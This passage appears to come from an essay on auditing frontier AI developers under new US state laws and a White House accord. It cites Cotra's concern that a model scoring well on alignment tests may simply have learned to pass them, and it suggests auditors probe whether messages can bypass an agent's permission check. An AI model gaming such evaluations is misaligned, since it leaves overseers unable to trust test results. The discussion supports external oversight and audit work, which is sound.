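Outside auditors will soon have to judge arguments like these. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. New York and California also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws therefore produce some incident data as well as the developers' own accounts of their testing.

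The White House accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary but has earlier deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

A passed automated test is not sufficient under any of these measures. They require frameworks, audits, reports and internal controls, and a red-team loop can provide at most some of the evidence. But requiring an audit doesn't settle what the auditor should accept. If auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, and that framework requires only a passed automated test, they could approve an agent without examining the assumptions needed to interpret the result.

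In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that developers' claims are ready for auditing. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has simply learned to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check both the investigators' judgment and the company's.

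That seems right for the largest risks, where nobody can yet write a claim that is both important and feasible to test. It is too pessimistic for a claim like the email company's, which states a failure rate, a setting and a period. An auditor could check how the company chose its tests, run new ones on the released version, have people reread a sample of the sessions that the grader passed, and try to send a message that bypasses the permission check. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could require companies to make claims in that form.
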